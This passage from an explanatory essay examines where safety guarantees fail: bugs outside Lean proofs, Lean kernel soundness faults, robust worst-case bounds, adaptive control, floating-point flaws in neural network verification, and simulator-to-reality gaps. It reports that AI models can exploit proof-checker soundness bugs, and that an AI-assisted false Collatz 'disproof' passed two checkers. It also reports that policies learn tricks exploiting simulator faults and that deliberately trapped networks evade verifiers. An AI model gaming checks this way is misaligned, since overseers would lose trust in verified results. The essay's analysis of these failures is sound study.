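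A 2026 test of lean-zip had a similar outcome. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes removing the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent, a version of Claude, wouldn't know the code had been verified. The agent then *fuzzed* the program, running it on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs. In about 19 hours it made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

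It did find two bugs elsewhere. Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program, reserves 24 bytes more than the size requested. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the total wrap round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files, which had no theorems. It accepted whatever size the file listed, and a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

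The 106 million clean runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they look, because the tools tested for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back. In its report, the agent attributed much of the memory safety to Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors even in programs with no proofs.

### Faults in proof checkers

A kernel is a small program, but it can still have faults, and in 2026 people found several in Lean's. One came to light in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that people use to guard against kernel faults.

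In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what happened. When the definition of a new data type uses another data type in a certain way, Lean's kernel converts the definition to a simpler form before checking it. The conversion dropped some parts of the definition, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression in those parts could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. nanoda did check those parts, but an unrelated bug made it accept a particular kind of invalid expression. The false disproof hid an expression of that kind in a part that Lean's kernel did not check.

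Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day. A week before Gopinathan's report, nanoda's developers had fixed the fault in their own program.

This does not cast doubt on ordinary checked proofs. People normally write Lean proofs through a front end, which would have rejected the invalid expression. A purpose-built program had to send the definition directly to the kernel to reach the fault. Anyone still worried can recheck old proofs with the repaired version.

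The fault does affect how much a second checker adds when someone is looking for a way past both. An honest mistake would have to fall by chance into a gap in each checker, which is very unlikely if the gaps are unrelated. But a person or an AI model can search for a proof that exploits both gaps. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that de Moura expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

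Some false proofs are easier to spot because Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one absurd input, its mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole text. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code. The compiler therefore appeared in the theorem's list of assumptions.

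Verification also fails when nobody runs the proof checker. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, describes errors in libcrux, an encryption library. A rounding formula in one specification added the wrong constant, so decompressing a zero could give 832. One lemma stated that 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. The checker should have rejected it, but the build system skipped the proof by default, while the documentation listed the proof as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. CE Labs had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code, and the running code did use the right formula. But users who read "verified" in the documentation would have assumed that a computer had checked the proofs.

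### Testing the boundaries

All of these failures were in places that the proofs did not cover, partly because of where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so we can't tell from their study how common those are. But they did search the verified protocols, and Yang and colleagues tested the whole of CompCert. If bugs had been as common in the verified parts as elsewhere, both groups should have found some there.

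Knowing where the boundaries are makes testing much cheaper. The shims, specifications and scripts in which Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. They built a toolkit to test these parts separately:

- For the shim, it duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false error messages.
- For the specification, it disables pieces of the program and checks whether verification then fails. If it still succeeds, the specification may be incomplete, as IronFleet's was.
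- For the verifier, it submits proofs that ought to fail.

The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but its designers already knew about these bugs, so this is not a fair estimate of how many new ones it would catch. One of the three it misses is the crash in Verdi's generated code, which happened only when a server was half a million requests behind.

Engineers can test proof checkers in a similar way. The Lean Kernel Arena runs several independent checkers on the same proofs and compares their results. Engineers can also avoid the unproved parts of a tool. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the developers of a control system for nuclear plants compile their code with CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

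These tests are possible because someone has written down what may happen at the boundary. UDP allows lost, repeated and reordered packets, so a tester can produce each on purpose. McCarthy's landing program also has a boundary with pilots, and nobody has a complete list of what pilots might do.

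## What does a worst-case bound leave out?

Engineers can't list everything that pilots, gusts of wind or worn motors might do, but they can often set a limit on how large each effect could be. *Worst-case analysis* starts from such limits. The engineer declares a set of disturbances or models and calculates the largest loss that any member could cause. The proof about the robot arm worked this way, with a cap on how much speed the motors could add between readings.

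The bound doesn't depend on how likely each member of the set is, so a bad guess about those probabilities can't invalidate it. But it holds only if the set contains the truth.

### A set of models instead of one

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a machine that makes a series of decisions. It has a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each step, and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of reaching each state after each action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Engineers usually estimate the transition probabilities from limited data. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that does well under the estimates may not do well under slightly different probabilities.

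A *robust* Markov decision process therefore replaces the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every transition model P that the engineer considers plausible. If V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under model P, the problem is to find:

max over policies π of [ min over models P in U of V(π, P) ]

Optimizing a worst-case bound resembles a game in which the engineer picks a policy and an opponent then picks the worst model for it from a set U. One way to build U is to include every model within some distance ε of the estimates, with a larger ε for transitions that appear rarely in the data.

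Suppose that a delivery robot takes 100 steps per trip, and that the engineer declares a crash probability of at most 0.002 per step. The worst model in the set has a probability of exactly 0.002 at every step, so the chance of a crash during the trip is at most:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Now suppose that a fault nobody listed adds 0.005 per step. The true figure can then be as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

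The arithmetic behind the 18% was correct, but the true model was outside U. If the engineer had declared a limit of 0.01, the wider set would have contained the true model, and the resulting bound of 63% would have held whatever was causing the crashes. Worst-case analysis can therefore cover an unknown unknown whose only effect is to raise a number that the set already limits. But the wider set gives a weaker bound, and few people would deploy a robot with only a guarantee that it will crash on no more than 63% of its trips.

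Widening the set doesn't help if the fault involves a state the model lacks. Suppose the model's states are the robot's possible positions and "crashed", and the battery catches fire. Each model in U divides all the probability among the listed states, so each assigns zero probability to a fire, however large ε is.

Some popular ways of building a set from data have a similar limitation. The set includes every reweighting of the observed outcomes that stays close to their observed frequencies. Reweighting can't add an outcome that is missing from the data, so a set built from dry test trips contains no snowy ones, however large it is. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) contrasts such sets with *Wasserstein* sets, which can also move probability from an observed outcome to a new one nearby.

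The formula also assumes that the opponent chooses P once and never changes it. In an example from Grand-Clément, a machine repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the engineer doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can guarantee a reward only half the time on average. A policy with memory does better by picking at random in the first round and using the result to earn the reward in every later round. But if a fault swapped the two actions halfway through, that policy would earn nothing from then on. Some robust models allow the probabilities to change, but the engineer has to know to use one.

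### Dynamics too fast for the model

Control engineers ran into the problem of missing states in the early 1980s. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own settings while it runs, so it can control a machine whose coefficients nobody knows. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were *stable*, which means roughly that the machine settles down instead of swinging more and more. The proofs didn't require the coefficients to be known, but they assumed an upper limit on the number of internal states and that the engineer knew the machine's *relative degree*, which determines how far it lags behind very rapid commands.

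In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) called this assumption unrealistic because every physical machine has fast dynamics that its model omits. They simulated one of the controllers on a machine that seemed to have one internal state but had two more, both fast and heavily damped. The system became unstable when the command included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles per second. At that frequency the machine's output lagged half a cycle behind its input, so each correction increased the error, and the controller kept strengthening its corrections. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

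An engineer can avoid dangerous commands but can't control disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues found that a steady oscillation in the measured output, at any frequency they tried, made the controller's settings drift until the system failed. In one run, with a command of zero and a constant disturbance, the output stayed level for a long time while one setting kept growing, and then the system became unstable. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output. If that remaining disturbance were one tenth as large, the failure would take 100 times as long, and most test programmes would end before it happened.

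Rohrs and colleagues thought it "futile to try to model these dynamics", since adding the missing states to the model would always leave out others at higher frequencies. They recommended using such controllers only with a stable backup or some other safeguard.

*Robust control* instead bounds the omitted dynamics as a class. Doyle (1996) writes in *Robust and optimal control* that people commonly see the field as a reaction to the shortcomings of earlier optimal control, and that its once controversial ideas had become mainstream by the 1990s. The engineer keeps the simple model but specifies, for each frequency, the largest fraction W by which the real machine's response may differ from the model's. In the simulation above, the simple model was wrong by about 13% at 1 radian per second and by about 113% at 16.1, counting errors in both size and timing.

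Let T be the size of the controlled system's response to a command, as a fraction of the command. Suppose that a controller with fixed settings is stable on the simple model, and that the omitted dynamics are linear and stable on their own. Then the controller is stable on every machine in the class if, at every frequency:

T × W < 1

The model's error acts like an extra loop around the system, and each trip around it multiplies a signal's size by at most T × W. If the product is below 1, the signal dies away. At 16.1 radians per second, W has to be at least 1.13, so T must be below about 88%. The engineer gives up some speed of response, but the guarantee then covers dynamics that nobody has identified, as long as their effect stays within the declared limit.

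*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists more than a dozen papers from the following years that made adaptive controllers robust to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) later proved that the signals stay bounded for any command if an algorithm keeps the controller's settings within fixed limits. Their proof applies to machines modelled with one internal state and to a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1985 example. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original proofs, because a bounded error can still be large.

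### Choosing and checking the set

The shape of a set matters as well as its size. Suppose a drone flies 10 kilometres out and 10 back at 50 kilometres per hour, in a wind of up to 10 kilometres per hour. A steady headwind one way is a tailwind the other way, so the round trip takes at most 25 minutes. But many robust models use *rectangular* sets, in which the opponent chooses the worst case for each state separately. The wind can then be against the drone in both directions, and the bound rises to 30 minutes. An engineer who relied on this bound would reject a battery that lasts 27 minutes, although it would be good enough in any steady wind. But 30 minutes is the correct bound if the wind can reverse while the drone is unloading.

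Engineers accept this pessimism because it makes the calculation manageable. Ou and Bi (2024) prove in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that solving robust Markov decision processes without a rectangular set is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Grand-Clément shows that with a general set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

Two reasonable uncertainty sets can also lead to opposite decisions. Gotoh and colleagues simulated a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand. Minimising the average cost over 100 simulated demands meant ordering 24 units. One standard uncertainty set raised the order to 44, to protect against rare but very costly outcomes. Another lowered it to 18, which left the shop more exposed to those outcomes than if it had ignored uncertainty. A smaller set of the first type reduced the standard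 deviation of the cost from 211 to 190, but it also reduced the expected profit by 22%. The best size depends on what the shop can afford to lose, and Gotoh and colleagues say that there is no correct one.

Another recent approach uses several candidate models to determine the size. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), the set consists of mixtures of the candidates, so it is small when they agree and large when they don't. This is easy to interpret, but if the candidates share a mistake, as the voting programs sometimes did, the set will be small and wrong.

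Past cases can show how often a set fails. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, take a set as given and estimate how often the outcome will fall outside it and how much the protection costs compared with perfect foresight. If k of n past outcomes fell outside the set, their estimate of the miss rate is at most:

(k + 1)/(n + 1)

With 4 misses in 99 cases, the estimated miss rate is 5%. On average the estimate is no lower than the true rate. In four test problems, sets built with the common target of 95% coverage rarely missed but cost far more than necessary. Engineers who choose the set's size after looking at the estimates need fresh data to check their choice, because that size may have done well only by luck. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) also learns the set's shape from data, so that the set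 is tight in the directions that matter for the decision.

These checks have the same limits as counting, since a set that has never missed in 99 cases still gets an estimated miss rate of 1%. The method also assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A change in conditions breaks that assumption, so a set that passed the check can fail later unless it is monitored in use.

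### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually take a small region around one image as their set. If x₀ is the image and ε the largest change allowed, they try to prove:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀

CLEVER estimated how large ε could be, whereas a *verifier* tries to prove the statement for a given ε. Many verifiers compute upper and lower limits on the values inside the network. Suppose the current label's score minus a rival's is 3a − 2b, where a and b are numbers computed earlier in the network. If the allowed changes keep a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, the difference is at least 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the rival can't score higher. These verifiers work layer by layer and check every rival. A *sound* verifier never approves a false statement, but it can fail to prove a true one because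 the limits often become looser from layer to layer.

What the proof covers depends on how the distance ‖x − x₀‖ is measured. A common measure is the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. With ε = 0.1, the set contains every pattern of faint noise, including many that no camera will ever produce. It doesn't contain the same picture moved one pixel to the side, because some pixels on a sharp edge would change from 0 to 1. A sticker on a road sign or a patch of snow also changes some pixels by more than 0.1, so those pictures are outside the set too.

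A larger ε can't solve this. At ε = 0.5, a uniformly grey image is within the allowed distance of every picture, so a network that gives two pictures different labels can't be robust around both. Some researchers use other sets of changes, such as all small rotations, but someone has to think of each set.

The proof also concerns only x₀. To describe a whole network, researchers report the share of test images for which the proof succeeded, but as with any test, the result may differ on other images. The proof shows that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a network that labels every image "7" would count as perfectly robust.

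### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Even inside the declared region, the proof may describe a different network from the one that runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, while computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 has one digit too many, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a sum can therefore change the result:

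- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and how many images it processes at once. On some systems the order changes from one run to the next.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Without altering the trained networks, they looked for images that the verifier only just approved, where a tiny rounding error could change the result. They found small changes that made the running network choose another label for some images that a verifier had certified as safe from any small change.

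Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further by building networks that detect how the computer is doing its arithmetic and fail only under certain conditions. One recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits when a graphics chip processed ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same chip processed them one at a time. The researchers then tested eight well-known verifiers on four kinds of these networks. All eight caught the easiest kind, but each missed at least two others. The verifiers correctly bounded the idealised network, which was a different function from the deployed one.

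The hardest kind of network never misbehaved in the eight computing setups the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still catch the problem, because nobody can list every order in which a complex system might add its numbers. These networks were also deliberate traps, and such large failures are very unlikely to arise by accident. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and change the label only when two scores are almost equal. The danger is greatest for someone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it.

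More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, since it would only describe the idealised network more exactly. Szász and colleagues mention *fixed-point arithmetic* as a possible solution. It stores each number as a whole multiple of one small unit, such as 1/256. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, provided no total exceeds the available range, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit that a verifier can include in its calculations. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest networks that use whole numbers, or verifiers that allow for every rounding error.

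For networks that keep floating-point arithmetic, Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer performs every sum in a fixed order and the verifier follows that order exactly, the verifier's bounds hold for the deployed network. But the proof would apply only to that setup, and the engineer would have to repeat it after changing the chip, the library or the number of images in a batch.

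## How well do simulators predict failures in the real world?

Verifiers work only when engineers can describe a system and its surroundings in fairly simple formulas. A car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road is usually too complicated for this, so engineers use a *simulator*, a program that calculates step by step what would happen. At each step, a physics-based simulator computes what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, and uses the laws of motion to calculate where everything moves next.

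To estimate a failure rate, engineers choose a probability distribution over situations, simulate many draws from it and count the failures. With importance sampling, they can estimate a rate such as 10⁻⁸ in simulation long before they could with road tests. But that estimate is for a simulated car in simulated traffic. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in use.

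### Where simulators go wrong

Some simulators use the right equations with the wrong parameter values. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares simulated and real robot arms, a policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so it moved more easily.

Other simulators leave out real-world effects. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a model car with its simulated copy. They say that battery voltage, sudden changes in light and the delay between a steering decision and the car's response affect only the real car. Human behaviour is even harder to simulate. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulated pedestrian who walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second, pauses once and walks on. The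 starting time, the distance before the pause and the length of the pause vary, but the pedestrian never turns back.

Contact between objects is hard to simulate because a tiny error can determine whether a gripper holds an object or drops it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines faults of this kind in robot benchmarks. One list covers 13 episodes of a robot placing a can in a basket. On replay, six recorded failures became successes and three successes became failures.

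A simulator's faults can matter more when a policy is trained in it, because the policy learns whatever scores well there, including tricks that rely on a fault. For example, if simulated objects stick to a gripper that overlaps them slightly, the policy may learn to push the gripper into them. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark from the company X Square Robot, warns that a high score may reflect only how well a policy exploits the simulator.

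### Randomising the simulator

Engineers rarely know every physical value exactly, so they often use *domain randomisation*, which picks new values for the uncertain quantities in each simulated run. For instance, a policy that works across a wide range of friction values is more likely to work at the real one.

The method covers only what the engineers vary, and only over the range they choose. Suppose a robot fails whenever floor friction is below 0.3. If the simulator draws friction evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, the estimated failure rate is zero. If it draws between 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate is 17%.

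*X2Real* varies the appearance of a scene, the set-up of the task and the robot's body, including lighting, table textures, object positions, instructions, camera settings, grippers and table heights. The best policy's success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. However, *X2Real* does not vary the weight of a bin. It instead calibrates the physics of its simulated robots against the real ones, and for tasks that test manipulation skill it randomises only appearance.

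### The same tests in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same tests in both. Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of a Californian test track from laser scans and photographs, then simulated 1,294 encounters between a self-driving car and the hesitating pedestrian. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of cases. They then chose two unsafe cases and five safe ones, and ran them 23 times on the track with a real car and a dummy.

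Stocco and colleagues tested a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane while the researchers blurred the camera images, added fog or noise, or applied adversarial changes. Each network had one version trained on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the differences between simulated and real results may come from training rather than the simulator's physics.

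| Study | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, track runs | 3 of 8 runs simulated as unsafe | 1 of 15 runs simulated as safe |
| Stocco and colleagues, blur, fog, noise and similar changes | 44 of 285 tests | 76 of 285 tests |
| Stocco and colleagues, adversarial changes | 16 of 36 tests | 0 of 36 tests |
| *SO-101 Bench*, robot arm | 10 episodes | 57 episodes |

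*Disagreements between paired tests. For Stocco and colleagues, "worse" means a more severe failure.*

The middle column contains *false alarms*, which waste a track test. The right-hand column contains *missed failures*, which are more dangerous because they can reach the public. Engineers who track-test only the scenarios that failed in simulation will learn the false-alarm rate but nothing about the missed failures.

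Fremont and colleagues also ran cases that were safe in simulation. In the one that failed, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28% at 95% confidence, even if we treat the runs as independent. Results also varied a lot between repeats, with the smallest distance in one test case ranging from 3 to 14 metres.

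In the model-car study, 25 of the 86 tests that succeeded in simulation failed on the real car. The tests were deliberately harsh, so simulation would presumably miss fewer failures in ordinary driving. Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which simulated successes needed a real test by choosing those in which the network had been unusually uncertain. This would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and skipped 44 tests, four of which (9%) would have failed.

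Whether a simulator produces more missed failures or more false alarms can depend on the task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes replaying real robots' commands in a simulator. Missed failures were more common than false alarms when the robots packed toys, but less common when they pushed a T-shaped block. The likely causes were simplified contact or friction in the toy task and slightly wrong friction or starting positions in the block task, so a single correction factor would not have fixed both.

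Many robotics studies report whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, which is easier than predicting how often they fail. If three policies fail 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in reality but 1%, 2% and 3% of the time in simulation, the simulated and real failure rates are perfectly correlated, but the simulator understates the real rates by a factor of ten.

Simulators can be unreliable even at ranking policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. With only five policies, a random order would reach 0.70 in about 12% of comparisons. Unfamiliar objects hurt the real robots' performance most, but SIMPLER didn't test them, and in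 VLA-Arena, layout changes appeared much more damaging. Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.875.

### What 1,000 clean tests add to a simulated 10⁻⁸

Suppose that a simulator gives a delivery robot a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per trip. Engineers pick 1,000 trips at random from those that were safe in simulation, repeat them with the real robot and see no failures. Let s be the share of trips that fail in simulation and m the share of simulated-safe trips that fail in reality. The real failure rate is then at most:

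s + (1 − s) × m

The simulator gives s = 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, the real tests show only that m is below about 0.3%, which is 300,000 times s. To lower that bound to 10⁻⁸, the engineers would need 300 million clean trips, as many as without a simulator.

The 0.3% is only an upper limit on the true rate. Any confidence that the rate is far lower has to come from knowledge of the physics, as with the untested snowy trips. The simulator also helps engineers find and fix failures, which lowers the true rate even if no one can measure it.

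### Adding a term for the simulator's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that statisticians should include a simulator's error explicitly when they fit it to real data:

real result = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here η is the simulator's output under conditions x, with unknown physical settings θ, and ρ is a scaling factor. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the error that remains even with the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth function, so a test at one speed also gives information about the error at similar speeds. This smoothness assumption is a structural prior on the simulator's errors.

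Correcting a simulator with real measurements works well between tested conditions but poorly beyond them. Suppose a simulated robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops from 2 metres per second in 1 metre, but the real robot needs 1.4 metres. If its brakes are weaker than simulated, it will need 8.75 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. If the brakes are as strong as simulated but act 0.2 seconds late, it will need 7.25 metres. A statistician who doesn't know the cause might add a correction that shrinks to zero far from the data. The central forecast would then be the simulator's original 6.25 metres, with a wide margin of error that depends mostly on the statistician's prior.

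Another test at 1 metre per second would separate the two explanations, because weak brakes would give 0.35 metres and late brakes would give 0.45. But it wouldn't show whether the brakes overheat at 5 metres per second. To extrapolate the discrepancy, the engineers need to know what causes it.

### Can small errors in the equations ruin a forecast?

The braking error grows gradually with speed, but in some nonlinear systems small errors grow much faster. In the *butterfly effect*, tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until a precise forecast is impossible. Frigg and colleagues argued in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (2014) that errors in a model's equations are a worse problem. A forecaster with perfect equations can deal with the butterfly effect by simulating many possible starting points and reporting probabilities. If the equations are wrong, those probabilities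 may be wrong too.

One can see this with the *logistic equation*, a simple model of a population that Frigg and colleagues also used. Let x be the population as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose that a forecaster believes:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Suppose a forecaster simulates a system in which each step replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The true rule multiplies this by (1 − 0.01x), which never changes a single step by more than 0.006. The forecaster knows that x starts between 0.299 and 0.301 and simulates that whole range. After six steps, the simulated values lie between 0.26 and 0.39, while the true ones lie between 0.53 and 0.63, so the forecast gives zero probability to every value that can occur.

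This problem is known as the *hawkmoth effect*, though *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people sometimes use the term loosely. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Navas, Nabergall and Winsberg (2017) accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes seem to destroy forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they question how often this happens. A model is *structurally unstable* if some tiny change to its equations fundamentally alters its behaviour, even if most tiny changes do little harm.

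In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms from Winsberg and various co-authors. They claim that *if* a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit its ability to produce probabilities that are useful for decisions. An example like the one above is enough to show that the danger exists, but not that a particular simulator is affected.

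A robot arm that keeps correcting its position toward a target shrinks small errors, while a car that must choose between yielding and driving on can magnify them. In several of Fremont and colleagues' unsafe track runs, the software switched back and forth between yielding and driving on. Engineers can check their own system by altering the simulator's equations in several small ways and seeing whether the estimated failure rate changes. If it doesn't, the estimate is robust to those alterations, though perhaps not to others.

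### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Some recent methods use paired tests to correct a simulator's average without explaining its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a policy's real success rate as:

average over all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

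Suppose 90% of 2,000 simulated runs succeed. In 60 tests run both ways, 85% succeed in simulation and 70% in reality. The correction is −15 percentage points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 75%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of tests, however bad the simulator is.

With a bad simulator, the interval is still valid but wide. In an experiment with 60 paired objects, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which saved about a quarter of the real tests. In another experiment, the simulated and real results were uncorrelated, and the simulations didn't help. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired tests, so more simulated runs can't remove it.

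The guarantee assumes that all test conditions are drawn independently from the conditions of use, and that the testers randomly choose which ones to repeat in the real world. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate these assumptions. About 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, represented everything the robot might handle, and the additional simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The interval also describes only average performance and does not cover rare disasters.

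Another version, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), produces intervals that remain valid even if testers check the results after every run and stop whenever they like. That suits expensive robot tests, but the intervals still estimate only the average.

### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics-based simulator takes months, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used neural networks that learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. These *learned simulators*, or *world models*, can start from a photograph and need no hand-written physics.

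Some simulators predict average performance very well. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, though its simulator received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies didn't have to react to the generated images. Physics-based simulators can also do well. *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically from real ones, reports 0.911.

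*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Veo video model against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. It also exposed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Told to grab a red block quickly, a simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. However, the episodes lasted only eight seconds, the simulation of contact with small objects was unreliable, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

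Learned simulators are weaker at showing how and when policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the learned simulator understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. These tests used a conventional simulator as the reference, so they don't directly measure how far the learned simulators depart from reality. But rare failures often begin where a small change in the scene sharply lowers the success rate, and a simulator that understates the drop will make a policy look safer than it is.

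Learned simulators sometimes predict success when a robot would fail, perhaps partly because their training videos mostly show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a simulator that showed a robot lifting a milk carton when the instruction said that the lift would fail. The video had no visible flaw to warn a tester. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences, ran them to see which now failed, and compared the results with a learned simulator's predictions. On one set of simulated tasks, the learned simulator gave high success scores to about 80% of the failures.

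Retraining on such failures reduced that share to between 30% and 43%, depending on the run. In the main comparison, it also raised the share of successes wrongly scored as failures from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the simulator gave low scores to almost everything, including 99% of successes, so it gave high scores to only 2.5% of failures. With a physical robot arm, retraining reduced the share of failures that looked like successes from 90% to 33%. When Xu and colleagues left one kind of altered action out of the retraining, the improvement carried over unevenly to that kind.

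A physics-based simulator stores the weight of a bin as a number that an engineer can check with a scale. A learned simulator's assumptions about weight, friction and failure depend on which videos its developers collected, and they are spread across the network's parameters, so there is no single number to check. The evaluations also require a judgment about whether each generated video shows a success. *RoboWorld* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* use another AI model for this, so a failure can also go unnoticed because that model misclassifies the video.

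## Is a written assumption better evidence of safety than a hidden one?

Every estimate of a failure rate relies on assumptions, even one made only by counting failures. Engineers write down some of these assumptions, such as the weight of a simulated bin, but leave many unstated.

### What a clean record takes for granted

Suppose a factory reports 3,000 shifts without an injury from its robot arms and concludes, by the rule of three, that injuries happen in at most one shift in 1,000. The report contains no model, but its conclusion, like any estimate from trials, requires independent shifts, unchanged conditions and a complete record of injuries. It also requires the factory to have decided in advance how many shifts to count.

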